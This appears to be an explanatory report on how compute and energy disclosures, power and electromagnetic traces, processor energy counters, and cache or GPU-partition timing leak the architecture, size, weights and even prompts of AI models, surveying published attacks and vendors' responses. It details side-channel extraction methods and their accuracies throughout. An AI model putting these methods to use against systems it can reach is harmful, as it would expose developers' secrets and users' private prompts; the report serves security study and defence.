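# Information leakage from compute and energy disclosures about AI systems

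## What compute and energy figures have to do with a model's secrets

The time and electricity that chips need to run an AI model depend on the model's design. Anyone who measures either one, or reads the figures in a company's report, therefore learns something about the design, including parts the developer would rather keep private.

Intelligence analysts drew inferences of this kind long before modern AI. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves, a CIA colleague, estimated the power consumption of a secret Soviet uranium-enrichment plant in 1959. Such a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes, so either figure can be calculated from the other. The Soviet authorities classified all information about electricity in the Urals. Reeves started from a censored magazine photograph of a control room, in which tape covered the names on a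 wall diagram of power stations and lines. He estimated 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the estimate turned out to be about 10 percent too high.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training AI models to enriching uranium, because both take large investments in equipment and outsiders can potentially monitor both. The paper calls the analogy imperfect. The analogy has a further weakness for anyone trying to repeat Reeves's inference, because a data centre's electricity use depends on the model, the chips, the software and the number of users.

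### Models, compute and electricity

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with other numbers the model has learned, and passes the result on. The learned numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The model's architecture consists of the kinds of layers it has, their number and width, and how they connect.

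In training, a developer runs the network over a large body of data to adjust its parameters. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word for OpenAI's models, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, an early 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

Engineers count computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP for every active parameter, meaning one used to produce that token. Training compute, the total for the whole training run, grows with the number of parameters, the amount of data and how many times the developer reuses that data.

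The simplest networks use all their parameters to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, treats the total count as a measure of stored capacity and the active count as the better guide to computation per token.

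Energy and timing figures therefore mainly reflect the active parameter count, which can mislead anyone who wants the total. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters, used less energy per query than a Llama model with 70 billion. Ranking the two by energy would put their sizes in the wrong order. The total count can be inferred in other ways. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated model sizes from the number of obscure facts a model can recall, and found that among mixture-of-experts models the total count explained 67 percent of the variation in recall, against 41 percent for the active count.

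Power is the rate at which energy is used. It is measured in watts and energy in watt-hours, so a 1,000-watt machine that runs for an hour uses 1,000 watt-hours. Among the CIA's analysts, Reeves measured power in megawatts, while the agency's economists measured energy in kilowatt-hours, which suited the varying loads of ordinary industry. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and other overhead, and its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI puts the overhead at 10 to 20 percent, a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2.

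Epoch AI's energy estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, shows how these quantities are connected. Epoch assumed 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token reply, which implies 200 billion FLOP per token and about 10^14 FLOP in total. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform nearly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, but Epoch assumed that it reaches only a tenth of that in practice, so the reply takes one chip about a second. At 1,050 watts per chip, including its share of server and building overhead, the reply uses roughly 0.3 watt-hours.

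Someone who got the 0.3 watt-hour figure from OpenAI itself could reverse the calculation and estimate 100 billion active parameters, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the other assumptions. If the chips actually reached 20 percent of their peak at the same power, the same energy would imply 200 billion.

*Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) reports that the energy open models in the Qwen 2.5 family used while generating text rose steeply with size, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger models have more and wider layers. They also tended to write longer answers, so energy per answer depends on both the model's size and the length of its answers.

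### What developers keep secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found training data and training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies. Ten of the companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

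A model's parameter count largely determines how much computation and memory a provider needs to serve it, and therefore how much serving it costs. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) suggests that providers may hide the parameter count because it would let outsiders check those costs. A competitor could use it to judge how much a price cut would hurt the provider, and a large customer could use it to negotiate.

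Architecture is also valuable because a better design gets the same performance from less compute. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including architectural ones, halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. A developer that publishes a more efficient design lets its rivals save compute too. OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" as a reason for leaving architectural details out of its GPT-4 report.

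Companies have reason to keep training data secret because it is expensive to assemble and, according to Bucknall and colleagues, because secrecy can help them defend against copyright claims. Compute and energy figures don't show which books or websites a model was trained on, but they can help a rival estimate how much data was used. Training compute depends largely on the amount of data and the number of parameters, so a rival who knows two of these three quantities can roughly work out the third.

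Two figures that look harmless can together reveal a developer's efficiency, meaning how much useful computation it gets from its chips and electricity. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Dividing the compute by the energy gives 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, which a competitor can compare with its own figure. Wan and colleagues report that by 2025 AI21 no longer disclosed its compute, energy or emissions.

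States have similar interests on a larger scale. Sastry and colleagues argue that training compute shows commercial competitors and geopolitical rivals how much they would need to invest to replicate a model's capabilities, and that secrecy slows the spread of those capabilities. Some details that regulators might request are so sensitive that only a few employees inside a laboratory can see them. A compute or energy total may help a rival estimate the cost of replicating a model, but it does not reveal the model's weights, which are the most valuable secret.

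### Four observers

How much of this an outsider can learn depends heavily on access.

| Observer | Access | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a probe on the device | Physical closeness to the chip or its power supply | Power draw or electromagnetic emissions, at many moments within one computation |
| A co-tenant, another customer whose program runs on the same physical machine | An ordinary cloud rental | Delays and sensor readings on the components that both programs share |
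| A customer who times responses over a network | An account with the model's provider | The time that an answer, or each piece of it, takes to arrive |
| A reader of reports | A copy of a filing, paper or web page | The totals, averages and ranges that a company gives |

Someone who attaches a probe to the hardware, shares it as a co-tenant, or times the model's responses as a customer is exploiting a side channel, a physical or timing by-product of the computation from which they can infer a secret. Someone who reads the company's reports relies instead on disclosures, which are figures the company deliberately gives to a regulator, a customer or the public.

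Access gets easier down the table, and the detail mostly gets coarser. Someone with a probe may see the power draw change as the chip moves from one layer to the next, and published attacks on neural networks use such changes. A customer who times responses gets only a few numbers per request, and these are affected by network delays and by queueing behind other people's requests. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) reports evidence that response times of commercial models correspond to those of comparable models on local machines, and through them to energy use. It also warns that the type of chip, the load and the model's architecture can change those times drastically.

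Some published figures are even coarser. Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, a single number for a very large and varied set of requests. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) objects that such single "average" queries, which companies report partly for confidentiality, hide how energy use changes with query length and model configuration. The missing detail makes the figures less useful for planning power grids but gives the company some protection.

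Readers of reports have one advantage, which is that a single line in a filing can cover a whole training run. A customer can time a model only once it is in service, long after training has finished, and a probe on one chip covers a tiny part of a cluster of thousands.

### Measuring a leak in bits

A common unit makes it possible to compare a power trace with a line in a report. Leakage in bits is the number of times an observation halves the range of values that a secret could have:

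leakage = log₂ (range before ÷ range after)

Both ranges are measured on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is the same length. Suppose an observer knows that a model has between 10 billion and 1 trillion parameters, a range of two tenfold steps. The developer then states that the number is between 100 billion and 1 trillion, which leaves one step. The range has halved, so the statement has leaked log₂ (2 ÷ 1) = 1 bit.

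On an ordinary scale, the same statement would shrink the range only from 990 billion to 900 billion, or 0.14 bits, which badly understates what the observer has learned because ratios matter more than differences here. Nikolić similarly argues that the difference between 30 and 32 billion parameters is of little consequence, and that gaps of 40 percent or more are the ones that matter in practice. If an observer needs the parameter count only to within a factor of 1.4 and starts from the range of 10 billion to 1 trillion, they need about 3.8 bits in total, and one bit is a sizeable part of that.

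The standard measure in information theory is Claude Shannon's mutual information, the average number of bits that an observation Y reveals about a secret X. *MicroWalk* (2018), a paper on finding side channels in software, defines it as I(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]. The range formula gives the drop in uncertainty from one particular observation, if all values on the logarithmic scale are equally likely within the range both before and after the observation. The average of that drop over all possible observations is the mutual information.

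*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) criticises mutual information as a measure of leakage because it averages over many uses, which fits poorly when an adversary sees only one output or a handful. For a company that publishes one figure a year, the leakage from a single figure is often more relevant than the average.

### What the number of bits depends on

Training the same model can require very different amounts of power, depending on the chips used. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have taken 8,000 Hopper chips and 15 megawatts, whereas 2,000 of the newer Blackwell chips could do it with four megawatts, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Unveils Blackwell GPU for Trillion-Parameter LLMs*. A figure in megawatts, without details of the chips or the length of the training run, therefore narrows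 down the model's size very little.

What a figure reveals also depends on who sees it. A regulator that receives a company's energy total under a reporting law may also have the company's chip inventory and can combine the two, while a newspaper reader cannot. Sastry and colleagues warn that information companies share with policymakers may leak to others and harm the companies competitively if security is poor or the reporting demands are too broad.

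How much a disclosure reveals also depends on what the observer already knew. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) accounts for this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much an observation reveals about a secret once some other fact is known. The correction can be large. Li's estimates from factual recall can be off by about a factor of three in either direction, so such an estimate provides about 1.1 bits to an observer who starts with a range of 10 billion to 1 trillion parameters. If it puts a model at 300 billion, the plausible range is 100 to 900 billion. The developer's statement that the number lies between 100 billion and 1 trillion, which would have provided a full bit without the estimate, now adds nothing.

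Prior knowledge can also make a figure more revealing. Lowenhaupt records that Reeves drew on 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Reeves could not work out any power figures from the control-room picture until he had matched the stations on the board to real places.

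## What power draw and emissions reveal about a network's structure

Different layers of a network require different amounts of work from a chip, so someone who records the chip's power draw often enough gets a trace that shows the layers in order. Researchers have used such traces to recover the full layer sequence of networks with more than a hundred layers, though these networks were far smaller than today's leading models.

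### Why a power trace follows the layers

Every operation on a chip switches transistors, and each switch takes a little energy. The current in the supply cable therefore rises when many of the chip's circuits are active and falls when they are idle. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, so a sensor near the cable or the chip can track the power draw without electrical contact.

Many of the experiments used networks that classify images. The main component of such a network is the convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, give the amount of computation in one of these layers as

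multiplications = (C_in × K × K) × (C_out × H × W) × batch size

C_in is the number of values the layer receives for each point of the picture, K is the side length of a filter, C_out is the number of filters, and H and W are the height and width of the output. The batch size is the number of pictures the chip processes together.

A convolutional layer with 64 input values per point, 64 three-by-three filters and a 56-by-56 output needs about 116 million multiplications to process one picture. The activation function that usually follows, which in the simplest case replaces negative numbers with zero, handles each of the layer's 200,704 output values once. The convolution therefore takes up a much longer stretch of the trace than the activation function. Doubling the number of filters doubles the multiplications, so the trace also contains information about the layer's width.

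Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations in parallel. Even the boundaries between a network's layers are visible in a GPU's signal. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* that a GPU finishes one step of a network before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply while the GPU idles briefly in between. Each step produces a segment of the signal, whose height depends on how many of the GPU's cores are working. A larger batch occupies more cores and raises the signal. Once all the cores are busy, a larger batch makes the segment longer instead.

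To infer a network's architecture from a trace, researchers first run many networks of known design on the same kind of chip. They label each moment of each trace with the layer that was running and train a neural network classifier on the labeled traces. The classifier can then identify the kinds of layers in an unknown network, and their order, from its trace. Further classifiers estimate the settings inside each layer (hyperparameters), such as filter size and width. These estimates must be consistent with each other because the output of one layer is the input of the next, and Maia and colleagues use that constraint to correct the ones that aren't.

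Width is the hardest of these settings to estimate because it can take so many values. Gao and colleagues estimate the number of multiplications from the layer's segment of the trace, then solve the formula above for the number of filters. They round the answer to the nearest power of two, since designers usually choose one. Their score for the number of filters was 99 percent with this method and 93 percent when they estimated it directly.

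### What a probe can pick up

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, held an electromagnetic probe over two microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and other simple devices. They opened the casing of one chip to get a cleaner signal. The networks were tiny, and the largest had three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons (units that add up weighted inputs). The researchers could count the neurons by looking at the recorded signal.

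Computation time revealed which activation functions the network used. ReLU, the simplest, averaged about 6 microseconds and softmax about 814. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages of 189 and 185 microseconds, but their times varied with the input in different ways.

Batina and colleagues also recovered weights. A microcontroller's power draw depends on the numbers it handles as well as the operation it performs, and moving a binary number with more ones takes more power. The researchers fed the network known inputs, predicted the power draw for each possible value of a weight, and kept the value whose predictions best matched about 1,000 measurements. In one case this gave 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89. They report no overall success rate, so it is unclear how often the method would fail on a whole network.

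Maia and colleagues studied GPUs and much larger networks. Their three-dollar sensor sat within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. The observer has to know the size of the network's inputs, but not their content, and needs the trace of only one batch.

After training on 500 known networks, the classifier labelled 96.8 percent of the readings correctly across 64 test networks and recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of them. Accuracy per reading is higher because convolutions take up most of the running time and are easy to recognise. Short, rare steps are harder, and one mistake is enough to prevent an exact match. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.99 for convolutions and 0.50 for average pooling, a step that shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring values. For the hyperparameters of 1,804 convolutional layers,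 accuracy was 96 to 97 percent.

An inexact copy may still be good enough for a competitor. Maia and colleagues reconstructed seven well-known image networks from their magnetic signals and trained the copies from scratch. The copy of ResNet-101 classified 91.9 percent of test pictures correctly, against 91.6 percent for the original. However, an attacker would need suitable training data. The classifier that interpreted the signals had also been trained on variants of several of these designs.

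The magnetic signal on the GPU's cable depended on the kind of operation, not on the numbers the chip was processing, so it revealed no weights. Reading weights from a GPU takes far more effort. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) did so in *BarraCUDA* on two Nvidia Jetson modules, which are small GPU computers that run AI outside a data centre, in devices such as cameras and drones. They assume that the attacker already knows the architecture and can open the device.

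A GPU can't add up all of a filter's multiplications at once, so it computes a series of partial sums, each of which involves only a few unknown weights. Horvath and colleagues compared predictions for these sums with the measured emissions. On the older module, they needed ten days to collect traces and another day or two to align them. On the newer module, they needed only a day for each step when the module processed one input at a time. They could then extract one weight every five or six minutes.

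Horvath and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced attacker could copy a moderately sized model, since many machines can share the work. At five minutes per weight, one machine would need about nine and a half years to recover a million weights, and a thousand machines would need about three and a half days. A billion weights would take the thousand machines nine and a half years. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

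In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe under the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters. Like almost all current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of near-identical blocks that combine information across tokens. The trace of a single token shows all 16 blocks in sequence, so an observer could count them.

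The researchers already knew the architecture and tried to recover the text. Among 50 medical and other sensitive keywords, they identified the word the model was writing with 97.2 percent accuracy. For words missing from their training data, their first 100 guesses included the correct token 67 percent of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000. They also reconstructed the rough meaning of prompts. Running a model at home therefore protects less than users may expect against someone who can get close to the machine, although these tests fixed the processor's speed and used short replies in a set format.

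All four experiments used a sensor very close to the hardware. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Liang and colleagues, *Clairvoyance*, which picked up a GPU's emissions from several metres away but recovered only networks with few layers.

### What software can read without a probe

Processors also measure their own power use, and a program on the same machine may be able to read the measurements. Intel's version, Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), is a set of counters that report the energy used by the processor's cores, the memory and other parts. AMD's processors have similar counters. Both are meant to let software manage power, and cloud companies use them widely.

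Gao and colleagues used these counters to recover the architectures of networks running on an ordinary Intel processor, without a GPU. The target network ran in one container, a closed-off software environment that shares the machine's operating system with others, and the attacker's program ran in another. The program had no access to the target beyond submitting a batch of pictures to it and reading the energy counters about 1,000 times a second.

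The researchers trained their classifiers on 10,000 networks and tested them on another 1,152, with between 2 and 152 layers. They report two separate results:

- For the structure, meaning the kinds of layers and their order, accuracy was 99.75 percent. This measure counts how many layers someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the recovered sequence, relative to its length.
- For the hyperparameters inside the layers, the average F1 score was 99.60 percent. An F1 score falls both when a classifier misses a correct answer and when it gives a wrong one.

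These scores are higher than those of Maia and colleagues, even though the counters gave about one reading for every 47 from the magnetic sensor. A better classifier explains part of the difference. When Gao and colleagues trained the older type of classifier on their own traces, using 500 networks, it reached 54 percent for structure, while their own classifier reached 96 percent.

The processor's slowness must also have helped. The target processed images in batches of 64 to 256, and the average layer lasted about 1,024 readings, or roughly one second, though some small layers lasted only one or two readings. A GPU would finish most layers far too quickly for 1,000 readings a second to show them in such detail.

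The results also depend on conditions that an attacker may not control. On a different Intel processor, the accuracy for structure dropped to 60 percent. Adding traces from 100 known networks on that processor raised it back to 98 percent. A web server running on the same machine reduced accuracy from 98 to 95 percent, and a program designed to put the machine under heavy load reduced it to 47 percent.

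On Nvidia's GPUs, a standard tool called nvidia-smi gives much coarser readings of the card's power draw and temperature. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) could take these readings about seven times a second without administrator rights. They first ran small transformers on a consumer card, the GTX 1660 Ti. Each transformer had an encoder, which reads the input text, and a decoder, which writes the output.

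A model with one encoder block and one decoder block drew about 6 watts while the encoder ran and about 20 watts during decoding. The decoding portion of the power trace looked like a staircase because the decoder had more text to process after each word. Models with more blocks drew more power and produced more steps. The number of steps seems to depend on both the length of the text and the number of blocks, so an observer who doesn't know the length could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

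The classification tests used an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. For nine transformers that the researchers had built themselves, a classifier always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units with which a block relates tokens to one another. It then identified the number of blocks with 96 to 100 percent accuracy. For eight public language models from four families, it identified the correct family 89 percent of the time on average. For eight vision models, the figure was 85 percent. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters.

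The experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues is closer to recognising an architecture than to extracting one, although they call it extraction. They recorded 100 traces of each model, trained on 80 and tested on the other 20, so every model in the test had also been in the training data. Identifying one of nine equally likely designs reveals at most 3.2 bits. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the test networks were not in the training data, and each convolutional layer had four possible filter sizes and two possible step lengths. These two settings alone could reveal up to 3 bits per layer, although the actual amount is lower because designers tend to repeat their choices.

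Recognition can still be useful to an attacker, since many companies build on a public model and may not want to reveal which one. The classifier also worked despite some interference, identifying the model family 89 percent of the time while a second program multiplied large matrices on the same GPU.

### PLATYPUS and the restriction of sensors

Until a few years ago, any program on a Linux machine could read Intel's energy counters. PLATYPUS, published by Lipp and colleagues in 2021, changed that by showing that software alone can use the counters as a side channel to extract secrets from Intel processors. Gao and colleagues report that Linux's standard interface now gives real values only to administrators and returns zeros to ordinary users.

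This restriction applied to software running directly on a machine's main operating system. Gao and colleagues found that programs inside a container could still read the counters without limit in version 20.10.18 of Docker, the most common container software. They told Docker's security team in July 2023. The team acknowledged the problem and asked the researchers to wait until 19 September to publish, so that it could release a fix first.

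Customers could also read the counters on some of the virtual machines Amazon rents out. Gao and colleagues had access on six of the twelve types they list, mostly large ones, including c4.8xlarge. A trace they recorded there had a similar shape to one from their own machine. They did not run the full attack on Amazon's servers, and an attacker would first have to get a virtual machine on the same physical computer as the target.

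Restricting access to a processor's energy counters leaves related signals exposed. Clock frequency changes with power draw, an effect the earlier Hertzbleed attack exploited, and ordinary users could read the frequency even where the energy counters returned zeros. Using frequency readings instead of energy readings, Gao and colleagues still recovered network structure with 99.04 percent accuracy.

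In 2025, ordinary users could still see Nvidia GPUs' power readings. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that dividing a GPU into compartments for different customers, which Nvidia calls Multi-Instance GPU, doesn't prevent the leak because the compartments share the card's physical sensors. When they reported the problem, Nvidia replied that customers with sensitive workloads should disable the readings, for instance when they use such compartments or its Confidential Computing mode. The company said it was evaluating how much more sensor data it could safely expose.

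Cloud companies can't simply remove these sensors, because they need the readings to keep the hardware stable. Restricting access to the readings would make it harder for customers to measure the energy use of their own models. It also wouldn't stop the machine's owner, who has administrator rights, or someone with a probe.

### From small networks to frontier models

None of these six experiments was an attempt to recover the architecture of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

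| Work | Device | Access | Largest network | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers | Probe, one chip opened | 16 hidden neurons | Structure and weights |
| Maia and colleagues | Nvidia graphics cards | Probe at the power cable | 101 layers | Structure and hyperparameters |
| Gao and colleagues | Intel processor | Software in another container | 152 layers | Structure and hyperparameters |
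| Horvath and colleagues | Two Jetson modules | Probe, device opened | A variant of EfficientNet, an image network | Weights, with the architecture known |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Nvidia A40 | Software, ordinary user | About 3 billion parameters | Which of several known models |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Probe under the board | About 1 billion parameters | Output words, rough meaning of prompts |

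The A40 is the only data-centre GPU in the table, and each model in those tests fitted on one card. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest of those models, and a provider has to split a model of that size across several chips.

A probe on one of these chips could reveal different things depending on how the provider divides the model. If each chip holds a few complete layers, the probe records only those layers. If each chip holds a slice of every layer, the trace may still show the number of layers, but the observer can't calculate their width without knowing how many chips share the work. In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips may hold different experts, so the load on each chip varies with the tokens that arrive.

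Mixed batches are probably an even bigger obstacle. In the experiments on image networks, the attacker chose the batch or at least knew the size of the pictures in it. A commercial provider combines requests from many customers, so its system may be processing a long prompt for one request while generating the next token for another. A layer's computation is proportional to its width times the batch size. A layer with 8,192 outputs that processes 16 tokens needs as many multiplications as one with 4,096 outputs that processes 32, if both have the same number of inputs. An observer who doesn't know the batch size needs some other clue to tell them apart. Maia and colleagues could recover the order of the layers without knowing the batch size, but not the hyperparameters.

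Other programs running on the GPU can also mask the signal. In a separate test by Maia and colleagues, accuracy fell below 50 percent when unrelated programs used 45 to 50 percent of the GPU's capacity. They also found that adding useless steps to a network kept them from reconstructing its structure correctly. The classifier still labelled those steps correctly, but the signal doesn't show which steps contribute to the network's output. The extra steps also slow the network down.

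An attacker also needs reference traces from hardware and software like the target's. When Maia and colleagues left the target's type of graphics card out of the training data but kept the software the same, accuracy ranged from 94 percent, where similar cards remained, down to 61 percent for the oldest card. A frontier developer may use its own software, and possibly its own chips, which outsiders can't easily obtain. Reference models are easier to obtain. Large open models are available, and even untrained networks would do, because the signal at the power cable doesn't depend on the weights.

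Software sensors are also limited by their speed. On Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4o, one chip does the computation for a 500-token reply in about a second. At seven readings a second, each reading averages over about 70 tokens' worth of computation, which is too much to distinguish individual layers. If a provider fills whole servers with its own model, other customers also can't run programs on them to read the sensors.

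Several factors would make an attack easier. A transformer repeats nearly the same block many times, so a few numbers describe most of its architecture, whereas an image network may need separate settings for every layer. A popular model also performs the same computation for months, so an observer can average out noise over many measurements. In the test with a web server running in the background, Gao and colleagues raised their accuracy from 95 to 97 percent by repeating each measurement three times. Attacks have also extended to newer hardware. Alhalawani and colleagues cite a later attack, Kraken, that extracts weights from Tensor Cores, the units that Nvidia's newer GPUs use for matrix multiplication.

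People with access to the servers, such as data-centre staff and hardware suppliers, are best placed to infer a frontier model's structure from power draw and emissions. They would probably learn the number of layers first, but that alone does not determine the parameter count. In a standard transformer, the parameter count grows with the number of layers multiplied by the square of their width, so a twofold error in the width produces a fourfold error in the parameter count.

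## What timing and shared components reveal

A program that can't read any power sensor can still learn about a model running on the same machine by timing its own work, which slows down when the two compete for memory and other components. A remote customer can time only the model's replies, but the speed at which text arrives is enough to put an upper limit on the number of active parameters.

### How programs on one machine slow each other down

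Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory close to the computing units, because fetching data from main memory takes much longer. When two programs share a cache, each pushes out some of the other's data. A co-tenant whose data takes unusually long to read back can tell that another program has used the same part of the cache.

Translation lookaside buffers (TLBs) leak information in much the same way. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations, and a TLB stores recent translations. The links between a processor and a GPU, or between several GPUs, store no record of earlier transfers. A transfer slows down only while another program's data is travelling over the same link, so this leak requires both programs to be using the link at the same time.

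Nvidia's vGPU system lets customers' virtual machines share a GPU by taking turns, in time slices that last milliseconds. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, point out that this rules out any method that needs simultaneous use, but that one customer's address translations are still in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) when the next customer's turn begins. They used these traces to identify the web pages that other customers opened on virtual desktops, with up to 91 percent accuracy. Nvidia decided that the leak was not a bug, though it said newer GPUs would isolate TLBs better.

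Jin and colleagues did not test AI models. A model that writes 100 tokens per second spends 10 milliseconds on each token, so a single time slice could cover many of its layers.

Contention follows a network's layers because most layers consist of large matrix multiplications. The matrices don't fit in the cache, so the software works through them block by block. A wider layer has larger matrices and needs more blocks, so it causes more rounds of cache activity. On a GPU, each step of the network also runs as a separate small program, called a kernel, and the pattern of launch times differs between models.

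### Architectures recovered from contention

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas used the block pattern in *Cache Telepathy* (2020). Their program shared a processor's cache with an image network and counted how often the network's software repeated each stage of a matrix multiplication. They used these counts to estimate the dimensions of the matrices, then inferred the layers from those dimensions. For the image network VGG-16, this reduced more than 5.4 trillion possible architectures to 16. For ResNet-50, it reduced 6 × 10^46 to 512.

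The two attacks gained about 38 and 146 bits of information, though an observer who counted only sensible designs as possible at the start would have had less to learn.

Giving each program its own part of the cache would block this attack. Anyone who could tell when the network started and finished could still work out its total running time.

In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that GPUs also leak information. Their spy program ran on the same GPU as a small neural network and recovered the size of one of the network's layers by reading the GPU's performance counters, which count events such as memory accesses. Nvidia later restricted these counters to administrators by default.

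*Leaky DNN* (2020), by Wei and colleagues, examines a GPU that two programs take turns using, one to train a neural network and the other to spy on it. Each time the spy program gets the GPU back, it has to reload whatever the other program displaced, and the size of this penalty depends on which layer was running. Wei and colleagues trained classifiers to infer the sequence of layers and their settings from these penalties. Training repeats the same computation thousands of times, so the spy has many chances to correct its mistakes.

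### Attacks across GPU partitions

Nvidia's main defence against GPU co-tenants is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own computing units, part of the L2 cache and channels to memory. Nvidia introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020 and revised it for the H100 in 2022. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) notes that servers with the earlier Pascal and Volta GPUs remained vulnerable because they lacked MIG.

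*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, confirms on an H100 that MIG stops one customer from pushing another's data out of the L2 cache, but shows that activity in one instance can still slow down another. GPUs use instructions called memory barriers to make sure memory operations finish in the right order, and launching a kernel triggers one. The barrier affects the L2 cache of every instance and slows one particular kind of memory read. A program in one instance can therefore detect when a neighbour launches kernels by timing its own reads.

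Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, so Cheng Gu and colleagues could identify the model in use. They could also tell when the model was reading the prompt and when it was writing the reply, and estimate the number of tokens in each. They reported their findings to Nvidia in June 2025, and the company acknowledged the report.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) attacked MIG on the GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. The GPU counts how often it reads each region of the processor's memory. By default, the driver (the software that manages the GPU) moves a region's data to the GPU's own memory after 256 reads. All MIG instances share the counters and the driver. A spy program can therefore trigger these moves repeatedly and time them to detect when a neighbour's program is keeping the driver busy.

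The researchers recorded 100 traces for each of 20 language models, and their best classifier identified the right model about 94 percent of the time. They then trained a classifier on traces from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on traces from Lambda, a commercial one. Accuracy fell to 72 percent, still far above the 5 percent expected from guessing.

That second classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads into memory. A commercial provider may load a model once and run it for weeks, so a spy that starts monitoring later would miss this burst. The estimate of reply length was off by only 4.6 tokens on average, but it also came from favourable conditions, with a single model of about a billion parameters processing one request at a time.

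Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said untrusted customers don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack does not need shared NVLink. They recommend giving each instance its own counters and using a driver that handles each instance independently. Nvidia's vGPU software gives each customer a separate driver but doesn't support the GH200's type of processor. The researchers also warn that delays might reappear in the program that coordinates the drivers.

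Partitions can also share the link to the processor. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Miao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Veiled Pathways* that an attacker in one instance could identify the language model in another from the amount of traffic on that link. The 2026 paper also cites *GhostAccess*, which distinguished machine-learning workloads across customers with more than 99 percent accuracy by observing the processor's cache.

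Like the method Chaudhuri and colleagues used with power readings, all four attacks recognise only models or workloads that the attacker has recorded before. Picking one of 20 equally likely models yields at most 4.3 bits of information. Model size is another limit. Half of an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for at most 40 billion parameters at one byte each, so the largest models don't run in partitions.

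### How Hertzbleed turns power into time

Hertzbleed, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, lets an observer learn about power draw without a sensor. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency to stay within limits on power and heat. When a computation draws more power, the processor may have to slow its clock, so the same number of steps takes longer:

time = clock cycles ÷ clock frequency

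A job of 3 billion cycles takes 1 second at 3 gigahertz and 1.034 seconds at 2.9 gigahertz. Even a program that always executes the same steps can therefore take longer to process some numbers than others.

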